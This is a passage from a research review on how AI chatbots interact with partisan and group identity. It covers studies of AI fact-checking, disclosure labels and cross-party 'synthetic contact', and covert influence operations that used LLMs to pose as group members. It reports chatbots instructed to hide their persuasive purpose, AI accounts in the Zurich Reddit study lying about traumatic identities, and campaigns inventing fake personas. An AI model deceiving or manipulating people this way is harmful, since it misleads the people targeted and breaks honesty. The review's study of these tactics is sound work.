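Fact-checking is a stricter test of whether people reject information from the other side, because a correction often embarrasses one party. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built left-leaning and right-leaning chatbots from GPT-5.1 and instructed each to reflect its side's politics. The left-leaning chatbot searched outlets such as *Mother Jones* and *The Guardian*, and the right-leaning one searched outlets such as Breitbart and Fox News. Across two experiments, 705 Americans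 rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about them, and rated them again. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

The chatbots lowered trust in false headlines and raised it in true ones, even when people saw the chatbot as politically opposed to them. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no difference. For true headlines that favored the other side, trust rose less when the chatbot also seemed to be on that side. For example, a Republican who doubts a true story that flatters Democrats is apparently harder to convince when the chatbot seems liberal. This comparison relies on people's perceptions of each chatbot's politics, which the researchers didn't assign at random.

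People also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. A campaign chatbot that labeled a true story false could therefore reduce trust in the story, perhaps even among the other party's voters.

The result agrees with earlier work on fact-checkers who openly favor a party. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found that corrections worked regardless of the fact-checker's political bias, and did not backfire. Group loyalty may influence people less when they are told that a claim is true or false than when they read an argument about what the government should do.

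### AI as a source outside the parties

People may also see AI as belonging to neither party, which could be an advantage when partisans distrust human experts. The Institute for Public Relations describes an experiment by Chung and colleagues in which 645 Americans read a false post about Democrats or Republicans and then a correction. The correction supposedly came from human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. Partisans' loyalties influenced how credible they found corrections from human experts, with or without AI help. Labeling the source as an AI or a crowd significantly reduced this bias.

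On average, participants found the AI's corrections about as credible as the experts' (3.89 and 3.86), so the AI label mainly narrowed the gap between partisans. *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang, 2023) also found that AI labels reduced partisan bias in response to corrections about the pandemic.

Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people in total. Fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones even when they knew an AI had been involved, and this was also true of people who had no favorable view of AI beforehand. In some cases, knowing about the AI made Republicans see less political bias in the fact-check.

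This reputation for neutrality may not be secure, or equally strong on both sides. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports an experiment in two countries in which AI fact-checking worked mostly for progressives. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, Republicans who saw the blank screen were more likely than Democrats who saw it to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings made both parties suspicious, which erased most of that difference. If politicians keep attacking AI companies, voters may see particular chatbots as belonging to one side before a campaign says anything about them.

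### Telling people that a message comes from an AI

A campaign chatbot that claims to share the reader's party or faith may also have to disclose that it is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. If people accept arguments only from other humans, disclosure should make a chatbot much less persuasive.

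Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether labeling AI-written messages changes how persuasive they are. The 1,601 American participants each read an AI-written policy message that was labeled as coming from an expert AI, labeled as coming from a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. The messages changed support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Compared with the human label, it lowered the effect by 1.04 points, which was not statistically significant.

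This is a fair test of a label's effect, because many people would not otherwise have known who wrote the message. Without a label, 39 percent thought a person had written it and 31 percent thought an AI had. With a label, 92 percent believed it. Older people did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers also chose issues most people had no firm opinions on, such as salaries for college athletes, and described the AI as an expert.

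Claiming to be human did not help a chatbot in conversation either. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, introducing itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. Together, the two versions raised support by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. The difference between them was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.065 points, so pretending to be human could have added at most about a fifth to the effect. Five weeks later, the difference was 0.018 points.

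These results are hard to reconcile with the extreme version of Turner's account, because a reader and a chatbot do not share even the broadest group, humanity. It seems more likely that people treated the AI as a source of facts. The results don't test the prediction about fake members, because none of these messages claimed to come from a member of a political or religious group. Readers might react differently to learning that an AI wrote "we Catholics" than to learning that it wrote about college athletes.

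Labels can also change how people see an AI without changing its influence. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people received advice from an AI that tended to flatter its users. Explicit warnings about the flattery made the AI seem less objective but had little effect on whether people accepted its advice.

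One kind of disclosure did reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. All of them knew it represented a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

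| Disclosure | Average attitude change, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI-generated | 13.1 |
| AI-generated, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI notice added little because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group realized they were talking to a chatbot. Showing people the chatbot's instructions cut persuasion roughly in half. They also argued back more, saw the conversation as more manipulative, and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure caused these effects, and the instruction to hide the chatbot's purpose may have annoyed people more than the purpose itself.

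The loss was larger than the 28 percent that followed the warnings of partisan bias, although the disclosure mentioned no group. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, topics and countries. But the warnings and the disclosure both gave people a reason to suspect the chatbot's motives and made them argue back. Part of the apparent outgroup penalty may therefore be ordinary suspicion of a source's motives, which people could also feel toward their own party's chatbot.

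## Whether conversation with an AI changes how people identify with groups

In the experiments so far, researchers measured how people's party or faith affected their response to a message. A message could also change how strongly people identify with their group. Social identity theory predicts that a message matched to the group will strengthen that identification. If chatbots had that effect on millions of partisans, they could deepen political division without changing anyone's mind about a policy.

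Researchers have mostly measured things close to identification rather than identification itself. They ask people how warmly they feel toward a group, where they think its members stand on an issue, or whether they count certain people as "us". Warmth is probably the closest substitute, but a lifelong Democrat can be fed up with her party and still feel that being a Democrat is part of who she is.

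### A fellow partisan who disagrees

Do Won Kim and colleagues measured warmth and perceived positions in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. Each of the 1,983 American partisans in the study chose the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. GPT-4.1 condensed these into one statement, which the participant could correct. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it. They then exchanged a few messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that spoke for one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them.

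Every participant talked to a chatbot. The table shows differences, in points out of 100, from the baseline group, whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. "Distance" is the gap between a participant's own rating of the statement and the rating they expected from a party's members. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Distance from own party | Distance from other party |
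|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −2.28* | 0.86 | 5.36* | −2.18* |
| Other party, agreed | −1.03* | 4.27* | 1.00 | −11.30* |
| Other party, disagreed | −0.74 | 2.28* | 0.83 | −1.36 |

When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with participants, their position on the issue did not detectably change, but they felt cooler toward the party and thought its members stood further from their own view. When 1,627 participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the difference in warmth had disappeared, but the extra perceived distance from their party was still 3.89 points.

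In the theory, how typical a member is depends on the ratio of their distance from the other group to their distance from their own. Before the conversation, participants placed themselves about 55 points from the other party and 13 from their own, a ratio of 4.2. Adding the effects of the disagreeing chatbot changes the distances to roughly 53 and 18 points, a ratio of 2.9. By this rough calculation, participants came to see themselves as noticeably less typical of their party.

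In Turner's account, people can resolve the doubt that a dissenting member causes by changing their own view or by no longer seeing the dissenter as one of the group. On average, participants didn't change their view. They rated the disagreeing chatbot as representing their party less accurately than the agreeing one, which suggests that they partly rejected it as a member. But they also revised their picture of the party, which they would have had no reason to do if they had dismissed the chatbot completely. They seem to have kept their own view and concluded that their party was further from it.

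The chatbot's instructions suggest a simpler explanation. The prompt for the disagreeing chatbots stated that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other, and it instructed the chatbots to correct this misperception. The agreeing chatbots got no such instruction. Participants may therefore have learned from the chatbot that their party was divided, whether or not they saw the chatbot as a fellow member.

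The manipulation check supports this explanation. Only 53.6 percent of people in this condition said that the chatbot had mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because it was so polite. If no one else had reacted, these people's perceived distance from their party would have had to grow by 10 points (5.36 ÷ 0.536) to produce the average effect. In a separate analysis of people who noticed the chatbot's stance, it grew by only 6.25 points, so people who missed the disagreement must also have shifted, by about 4 points. This estimate is rough, since people who notice disagreement may differ from those who don't, but it suggests that the chatbot could change people's picture of their party even when they didn't notice that it disagreed with them.

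Some exploratory results fit the theory better. Democrats who talked to a Democratic chatbot that disagreed with them ended up 2.6 points closer to the middle of the scale on their issue than Democrats whose Democratic chatbot agreed with them. But a disagreeing Republican chatbot moved Democrats almost as far, by 2.3 points, so sharing a party may have contributed little. Neither disagreeing chatbot detectably moved Republicans.

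Participants' satisfaction showed little sign of the black sheep effect. It fell by 0.80 points on a five-point scale when their own side's chatbot disagreed with them and by 0.71 when the other side's did. Their trust in AI fell about twice as much when the disagreement came from their own side's chatbot (0.50 versus 0.26). However, it also fell by 0.45 after a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, which the black sheep effect cannot explain. People seem to distrust a chatbot from either party when its position doesn't fit that party.

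### Conversations with the other side

The chatbot that was from the other party but agreed with participants had the largest effect on feelings between the parties. It made participants 4.27 points warmer toward their opponents and made them see the other party's position as more than 11 points closer to their own. The gain in warmth appeared among both Democrats and Republicans, and on economic issues as well as more divisive ones, but it had disappeared a month later.

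Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that meeting members of another group can reduce prejudice, especially when the two sides cooperate as equals. Partisans tend to avoid such meetings. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot, which they called synthetic contact, could substitute for meeting someone from the other party. They ran five experiments with a total of 3,960 American partisans.

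Their first experiment measured how much people disliked the idea. Participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and a period of thinking about their own death. The period grew longer or shorter until they found the two equally unpleasant, and they had to carry out their final choice. On average, three minutes with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chatbot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes, so most of the average difference comes from a minority who strongly wanted to avoid a human opponent.

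In the second experiment, 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot how the other party thinks about the environment. Their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points. This experiment had no control group, but later ones compared a chatbot that represented Republicans with one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. Among 679 Democrats, average warmth toward Republicans was 29.2 after the political conversation and 17.0 after the one about pets. It was 17.1 in another group that played the video game Space Invaders.

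These gains are much larger than the 2.28 points that Kim and colleagues found for a disagreeing chatbot from the other party. Among people who noticed the chatbot's stance, that effect shrank to 0.72 points and was not significant. But the tasks were very different. Kim's participants heard an opponent dispute their view on the issue they cared about most, while Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people to find out what the other side thinks and, in the video game experiment, to play a policy researcher. People can like an opponent more easily when they are interviewing them than when they are losing an argument to them. The baselines also differed, since one study used a fellow partisan who agreed with the participant and the other used small talk.

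The information people learned seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's friendliness. On a scale from 1 to 5 for pro-environmental consumer attitudes, Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16, but the actual average was 3.73. The Republican chatbot's answers averaged 3.08. The chatbot exaggerated the difference between the parties, as other studies of role-playing models would suggest. Democrats exaggerated it far more, so talking to the chatbot made their beliefs more accurate. When another LLM rated the conversations, the political chatbots differed from the one about pets mainly in how often they contradicted stereotypes.

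Participants might have guessed that the researchers wanted them to feel warmer after such a conversation. A further experiment with 1,069 people is less open to that objection because it measured a choice that had consequences for the participants. After five minutes with either the political chatbot or the one about pets, they chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes. Of those who had used the political chatbot, 67 percent chose to talk, compared with 61 percent of those who had used the pet chatbot.

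The warmth faded quickly. In the last experiment, with 1,104 Democrats, the political chatbot immediately raised warmth toward Republicans by 9.75 points. A week later the difference was 1.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers pooled this follow-up with an earlier one and found a small remaining effect of 0.12 standard deviations, mainly among the more extreme partisans.

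It is less clear that people need a conversation to get these benefits. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnvoy*, had Japanese university students work on a task with a chatbot that represented Chinese students at Japanese universities. The chatbot drew on a real discussion among Chinese students, and a comparison group read the same material as a document. Attitudes improved in both groups on most measures, and the chatbot had no statistically significant advantage. Its estimated benefits for anxiety and perspective-taking were medium to large, so a bigger study might confirm them. Some students, however, relied on the chatbot to take the Chinese students' perspective for them. They also found it hard to see individuals behind a single voice that represented the whole group.

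Warmer feelings toward opponents may come with slightly cooler feelings toward one's own side. In the experiment with 500 people, warmth toward the participant's own party fell by 1.07 points (p = 0.05), close to the 1.03-point drop for the agreeing opponent in Kim's experiment. Both estimates are small, and the first was made without a control group.

### Redrawing the group

A conversation can also change whom people count as members of their group. The common ingroup identity model, which Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed from social identity theory, proposes that people treat outsiders better once they see them as part of a larger group that includes both sides, because the favoritism they show their own group then extends to the outsiders. Changing who belongs to the group can also affect persuasion, as David and Turner's experiments with feminists showed.

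According to the model, people can see the larger group in two ways. In one-group categorization, the old division disappears, as in "we are all Americans". In dual categorization, people keep their original groups within the larger one, as in "both American and Latin American". Minorities often prefer the dual version because they can keep an identity they value.

Another problem with the one-group version is that majority members tend to picture a typical member of the larger group as someone like themselves, which makes everyone else look like a poor example of it. A sense of unity can also make majority members less willing to act against discrimination, because they notice it less.

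Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, tested the model with GPT-4o and 658 White Americans who were not of Latin American origin. Each participant described how they thought Latin American immigrants and other Americans could best live together, then discussed it with the chatbot for five rounds. The chatbot presented these immigrants as fellow Americans, as both American and Latine (a gender-neutral term for people of Latin American origin), or as a separate group whose culture clashed with American life. In a control condition, it changed the subject to everyday technology.

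Participants then said how far they saw the immigrants as part of one group with other Americans, as having a dual identity, or as separate. The table shows differences from the control condition in standard deviations, with an asterisk for significant ones:

| Chatbot's framing | One group | Dual identity | Separate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow Americans | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.32* |
| Both American and Latine | 0.05 | 0.39* | −0.29* |
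| Separate | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Both inclusive framings made people see the immigrants as less separate, and the dual framing also made people more likely to see them as having a dual identity. Even the framing designed to make people see everyone as one group did not do so, and neither did the others. People may find it easier to accept that someone is both American and Latine than to stop noticing the difference.

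Behavior changed even less. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to act on immigrants' behalf, for example by signing a petition. The average was 3.85 after the fellow-American framing and 3.45 in the control condition (p = 0.032), but an overall test across the four conditions was not significant. Willingness to give money or goods did not differ significantly. Participants could also leave an email address to hear from three organizations that help immigrants. They signed up for an average of 0.30 organizations after the fellow-American framing and 0.27 in the control condition.

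The way Jeboda and colleagues excluded participants makes even the changes in categorization less certain. After the conversation, participants had to identify what the chatbot had mainly talked about. In the fellow-American condition, 65.2 percent failed, often because they chose the description of dual identity. Two coders who didn't know the conditions classified nearly all of these conversations correctly, so the chatbot had followed its instructions. The researchers therefore decided to accept the dual-identity answer in that condition.

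They still excluded 34.8 percent of people there and 25.4 percent in the dual-identity condition, compared with 2 percent in the control condition. People who reject the idea that immigrants are fellow Americans may be more likely to misremember a conversation about it. Excluding them would make the remaining participants look more welcoming even if the chatbot had no effect.

The separate-identity chatbot did not deepen the division. The confidence interval rules out an increase in separate categorization of more than about 0.17 standard deviations. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that people resist openly hostile descriptions of a group. They also compared the wording of the conversations and found that shared American identity was about as prominent a theme in the separate-identity condition as in the inclusive ones. This could mean that GPT-4o softened its message, or just that all conversations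 about immigration use similar words.

This is reassuring about a single conversation with one model, but a campaign that wanted to divide people could repeat the message, choose a more compliant model, and appeal to emotion, whereas these chatbots relied on argument. Among people who talked to the separate-identity chatbot, those whose own words came closer to its message were less willing to help immigrants, although they may have felt that way beforehand.

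### The missing test of identification

None of these experiments shows that an AI strengthened people's identification with a group they already belonged to. Jeboda and colleagues asked participants whether immigrants count as Americans, but not how much being American matters to the participants themselves. The experiments on synthetic contact measured feelings about parties, and those on matched messages, such as the role-play study, measured attitudes toward policies.

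The result closest to such an effect comes from Kim and colleagues' baseline condition, in which people talked with their own party's chatbot and it agreed with them. The gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other party grew by 1.76 points after the conversation (confidence interval 0.49 to 3.02). That could mean more affection for their own party, more dislike of the other, or both. The study had no group that discussed something neutral, so the change could also reflect how people answer the same question a second time.

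If the chatbot did cause this growth, the disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party reduced polarization less than it first appears. In the same analysis, the change in its condition was 2.73 points more favorable than in the baseline condition, but 1.76 of those points came from the gap growing in the baseline. The gap shrank by only about 1 point among participants who talked with the disagreeing chatbot from their own party.

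Participants also liked the agreeing chatbot from their own party best and were most willing to have similar discussions with it again. People who can choose their chatbot may therefore choose the kind that widens the gap. Nobody has tested the effects of months of such conversations.

Before the conversation, Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they considered themselves strong or not very strong supporters of their party. Asking again afterward, and adding a control group that talked about cats and dogs, would have shown whether an agreeable chatbot makes people stronger partisans. A finer scale would also help, because a single conversation is unlikely to move many people from "not very strong" to "strong".

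## Group-matched AI messages in real campaigns

Covert campaigns imitated political, racial and religious groups well before LLMs could write their messages. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election. Its campaign is also the only one covered here whose effect on attitudes researchers have tried to measure.

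### Russian employees posing as Americans

In 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice charged the agency with conspiring, from 2014 onward, to obstruct the bodies that enforce disclosure of foreign involvement in American politics. HSToday, a homeland security news site, lists some of the social media pages that prosecutors named, including Blacktivist, United Muslims of America, Army of Jesus and Heart of Texas. Many had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016.

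Facebook told Congress that the agency's ads reached 11.4 million users and its free posts 126 million, according to The Day's *13 Russian suspects indicted for interference in 2016 US election*. On May 21, 2016, the agency's Heart of Texas page promoted a rally to "Stop Islamization of Texas", while its United Muslims of America page promoted one to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. The agency addressed each group in that group's own name and also supplied its outgroup, which should make both memberships highly salient.

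*Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* describes how the agency's accounts used racial and political identities to enter separate communities of real users. In the month before the election, people who replied to or discussed the accounts were overwhelmingly supportive. *Talking to Trolls* reports that they were especially supportive of accounts posing as members of an ideological group, on the left or the right. Tweets from accounts that presented themselves as Black Americans drew particularly high engagement, according to Lawfare's *Why Black Trolls Matter*, which summarizes *Black trolls matter* by Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022).

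These findings fit the prediction that people trust sources from their own group. But people choose whom to follow, and a conservative who applauds a fake conservative's tweet probably agreed with it already. Nobody posted the same tweets from accounts without a persona, so it is unclear how much of the engagement came from the persona and how much from the content.

### Exposure and attitudes in 2016

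Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested whether people who saw more of the agency's tweets changed their views more. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, again just before the election, and after it. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from every account these users followed, and used Twitter's later list of Russian accounts to find the agency's tweets.

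One percent of the participants (about 15 people) accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent (about 150 people) accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of the agency's tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average participant's feed contained about 4 of these tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

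Eady and colleagues then found no meaningful relationship between each person's exposure and changes in their positions on eight issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Equivalence tests ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 outcomes. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier sample-size calculations, that limit is 5 points, so the tests could have missed effects as large as many found in randomized experiments.

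The exposure lowered voting support for Donald Trump by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The upper end is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points), although Hillary Clinton would also have needed states she lost by more.

The study is better evidence about the campaign than about group matching. Eady and colleagues did not separate tweets by persona, and they point out that their estimates depend largely on the heavily exposed users, who were mostly committed Republicans. The null result therefore applies mainly to people who already supported Trump and could not have become much more supportive. It provides almost no evidence about how Black users responded to the accounts posing as Black activists, which drew so much engagement.

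By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposure was also secondhand, through retweets by ordinary accounts that participants followed. People often saw these tweets because a real acquaintance had shared them, so someone in their own group may have vouched for an account that only pretended to belong to it.

Exposure wasn't random either, since the agency chose its targets and people chose whom to follow. Comparing each person with herself at an earlier date controls for stable traits, such as being a lifelong Republican, but not for anything that changed during the campaign and affected both her feed and her opinions. The researchers also couldn't tell which tweets people read, and they examined only one platform.

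### GPT-3 writing for racial and religious groups

Hundreds of people worked on the Russian effort. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, tested how much of that work OpenAI's GPT-3 could take over. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* covers six tasks, from repeating a theme in many short posts to rewriting news articles with a different slant.

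One task, which the researchers called narrative wedging, used group matching for hostile purposes. GPT-3 wrote messages for members of particular groups, often defined by race or religion, to push them toward some action or widen divisions. A person working with the model could produce credible messages in minutes. GPT-3 also used stereotypes and racist language, which particularly concerned the researchers. In an interview about the tests, CSET said that a human had to help engineer the prompts and that the model seemed most useful for extreme content.

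In the wedging test, the researchers themselves judged the messages credible. They did not show that members of the groups believed the messages came from one of their own, and the stereotyped language is a reason to doubt it. Wang and colleagues later found that newer models often described a group the way outsiders would.

CSET measured opinions in a separate test of persuasion, in which GPT-3 tailored some messages to readers' political ideology or affiliation. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. This figure is hard to compare with the others, because doubling could mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 30 to 60. It also measures the combined effect of five selected messages, so it doesn't show how much more persuasive matched messages were than unmatched ones.

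CSET called its results a low-end estimate of what a well-funded adversary could do with such systems. It recommended targeting the infrastructure behind automated campaigns, such as fake accounts, because GPT-3's text was too hard to distinguish from human writing.

### An Israeli firm's Jewish students and African Americans

By 2024, companies and governments were using LLMs in this way. STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favor of Israel during the war in Gaza. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that STOIC used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent people, with biographies based on variables such as age, gender and location. In *Adversarial Threat Report* (2024), Franklin, Hundley and colleagues at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describe finding accounts that posed as Jewish students,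 African Americans and "concerned" citizens.

Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs allocated about $2 million to the campaign, according to *Israel secretly targets U.S. lawmakers with influence campaign on Gaza War* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The ministry denied any involvement. The campaign's accounts focused on more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats. A set of linked websites appeared to target younger progressive Americans, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

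The imitation was often poor. The Jewish news agency JTA reports that accounts supposedly belonging to Black men posted as a "middle-aged Jewish woman". OpenAI found two or more accounts with the same profile picture replying to one post, and a comment about Qatar "buying up" America under a post about Trump's taste in music. When the accounts commented on the pages of news organizations and politicians, real users often called the comments propaganda. The theory predicts this reaction when readers decide that a group member is fake, though people who disliked the message might also have called a real member's comments propaganda.

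Ritchie Torres, a Black congressman who already strongly supported Israel, called the campaign racist and said "There's no correlation at all between race and Israel" in Congress. His objection resembles Hogg and Reid's point about fit, because a shared race gives a reader little reason to listen on a topic that doesn't divide people by race.

### Iranian partisans and an invented Sikh movement

According to OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024), an Iranian operation that security researchers call Storm-2035 used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for websites that posed as either progressive or conservative. It also wrote short comments for X accounts that posed as supporters of each U.S. presidential candidate. This method, partisan role-play, added little or no persuasive effect when Hackenburg and colleagues tested it. Unlike in that test, Storm-2035's operators could openly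 claim a side.

OpenAI banned the accounts in August 2024, but the operation came back. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes the later version, in which operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian for about a dozen tweets at a time and posted them from accounts posing as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. One Spanish tweet about Trump contained the phrase "we Latinos raise our voices", in OpenAI's translation. Experiments with AI text have so far mostly avoided such open claims to group membership. The operators also made mistakes. For example, an account that normally posted in English about Scotland once posted in Spanish about Gaza.

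Accounts in a Chinese network posed as Sikhs in several countries and invented an activist movement, Operation K, which called for pro-Sikh protests in Australia and New Zealand. Franklin and colleagues think AI probably generated its posters. They removed the network before it found a real audience.

AI images can also depict a group without using a spokesperson. In March 2024 the BBC reported that Trump supporters made and shared AI-generated pictures of Black people posing happily with him. Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host in Florida, acknowledged making one. The BBC found no evidence linking the pictures to Trump's campaign. Such a picture suggests to Black viewers that people like them support Trump, which is an attempt to change the group's prototype. The BBC did not test whether the pictures convinced viewers of this support.

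The measured reach of the three covert operations was small:

| Operation | AI output | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|
| STOIC | Comments, articles, invented biographies | About 500 followers on Facebook pages and 2,000 on Instagram |
| Chinese network posing as Sikhs | Images, probably | About 2,700 page followers and 1,300 group members |
| Storm-2035 in 2024 | Articles and comments | Few or no likes and shares |
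| Storm-2035 in 2025 | Comments | Typically 150 to 350 views per tweet and no likes |

Gizmodo found that the Iranian posts of 2024 had between 8 and 207 views in the screenshots OpenAI released. The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers for STOIC's accounts across X, Facebook and Instagram, but many may have been bots, and Meta found signs that the firm had bought likes and followers from Vietnam.

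Nobody measured attitudes in any of these cases. OpenAI rated their impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads. OpenAI placed STOIC in category 2, for activity on several platforms without real people amplifying it, and the 2025 Iranian operation in category 1. A campaign could score low on this scale and still persuade most of the few people who read its messages.

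The size of a network's following did not depend on whether it used AI. The largest network in Meta's report, with about 3.4 million followers, came from Bangladesh, and the report mentions no AI content in it. Some of the network's pages used the name of an opposition party while posting attacks on that party.

### Borrowed faces in the 2026 midterms

The campaigns before the American midterm elections of November 2026 relied more on video. In early September, AI-fabricated clips of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher attacking Democrats began to appear on X, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Some urged viewers to join a campaign called #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. US intelligence attributes the clips to Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote*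 (2026). *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, describes related videos that misused ordinary people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates.

For a Democratic viewer, a fake De Niro is a named ingroup source, since the real one has campaigned against Trump for years. Social identity theory doesn't clearly predict that the clips would persuade Democrats. A Democrat who calls all Democrats criminals seriously violates the group's norms, so viewers might condemn him, as in the black sheep effect, or conclude that the clip is fake. The clips may have been more useful with Republicans, who could take them as proof that even famous Democrats had turned against their party.

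Reported audiences were far larger than in 2024, but Bloomberg found that the operators used many bots to inflate the view counts. The real audiences may have been much smaller.

A commercial operation may have more genuine reach. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators", a video business in which paid actors perform AI-written scripts. Their nearly identical videos attack Democrats and reach millions of viewers. An actor can give an AI script an accent, an age and a way of dressing, all of which signal group membership more clearly than text does. A well-cast actor might therefore make a partisan voice easier to recognize than it was in GPT-4's role-play.

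Other operators used AI text to invent members of an immigrant community. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts from China that invented US-based people and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticizing the United States. The fake group served as the influencer's audience, a reversal of the usual roles. In a separate report, OpenAI described other Chinese clusters that criticized American data centers and tariffs. It said this activity was significant because of the arguments being tested, not because it appeared to have changed public opinion.

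False stories can also reach readers without any sign of which group they came from. On October 20, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. If an AI source reduces partisan bias toward false claims, as it did for corrections, a chatbot could make a story believable to voters who would have rejected it from a political opponent, without any need to match the message to their group.

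### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure changes of opinion among people who did not know they were in a study. They secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

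The comments came in three versions. For generic comments, the writing model was given only the post. For personalized comments, a second model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the writing model used those guesses. For community-style comments, the researchers trained a model on past comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like the forum's successful members. Comparing community-style with generic comments would come close to a field test of matching a group's voice, with the forum as the group.

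In many comments, the AI accounts also claimed an identity, such as a male rape survivor, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not randomly assign these identities as a separate condition, so they could not measure how much a claimed identity contributed to persuasion. The identities also did not always match the reader's. A Black opponent of Black Lives Matter may impress a white reader because he seems to be arguing against his own group's side, rather than because he belongs to the reader's group.

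The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and that the accounts had lied about traumatic experiences to people who were discussing personal matters in good faith. The researchers answered that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it, that the topic was important, and that telling users would have ruined the test. Secrecy has some methodological justification, since people who expect persuasion respond differently, but that doesn't explain why the accounts had to claim to be rape survivors.

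The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. In a draft summary, the team claimed that the AI comments earned deltas more often than people's comments. Other researchers cannot check that claim or the comparison between versions without a published paper or data. A delta is also a public statement, so some deltas could reflect public compliance, as in the conformity experiments of 1990, rather than a change in belief.

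### Why reach says so little about persuasion

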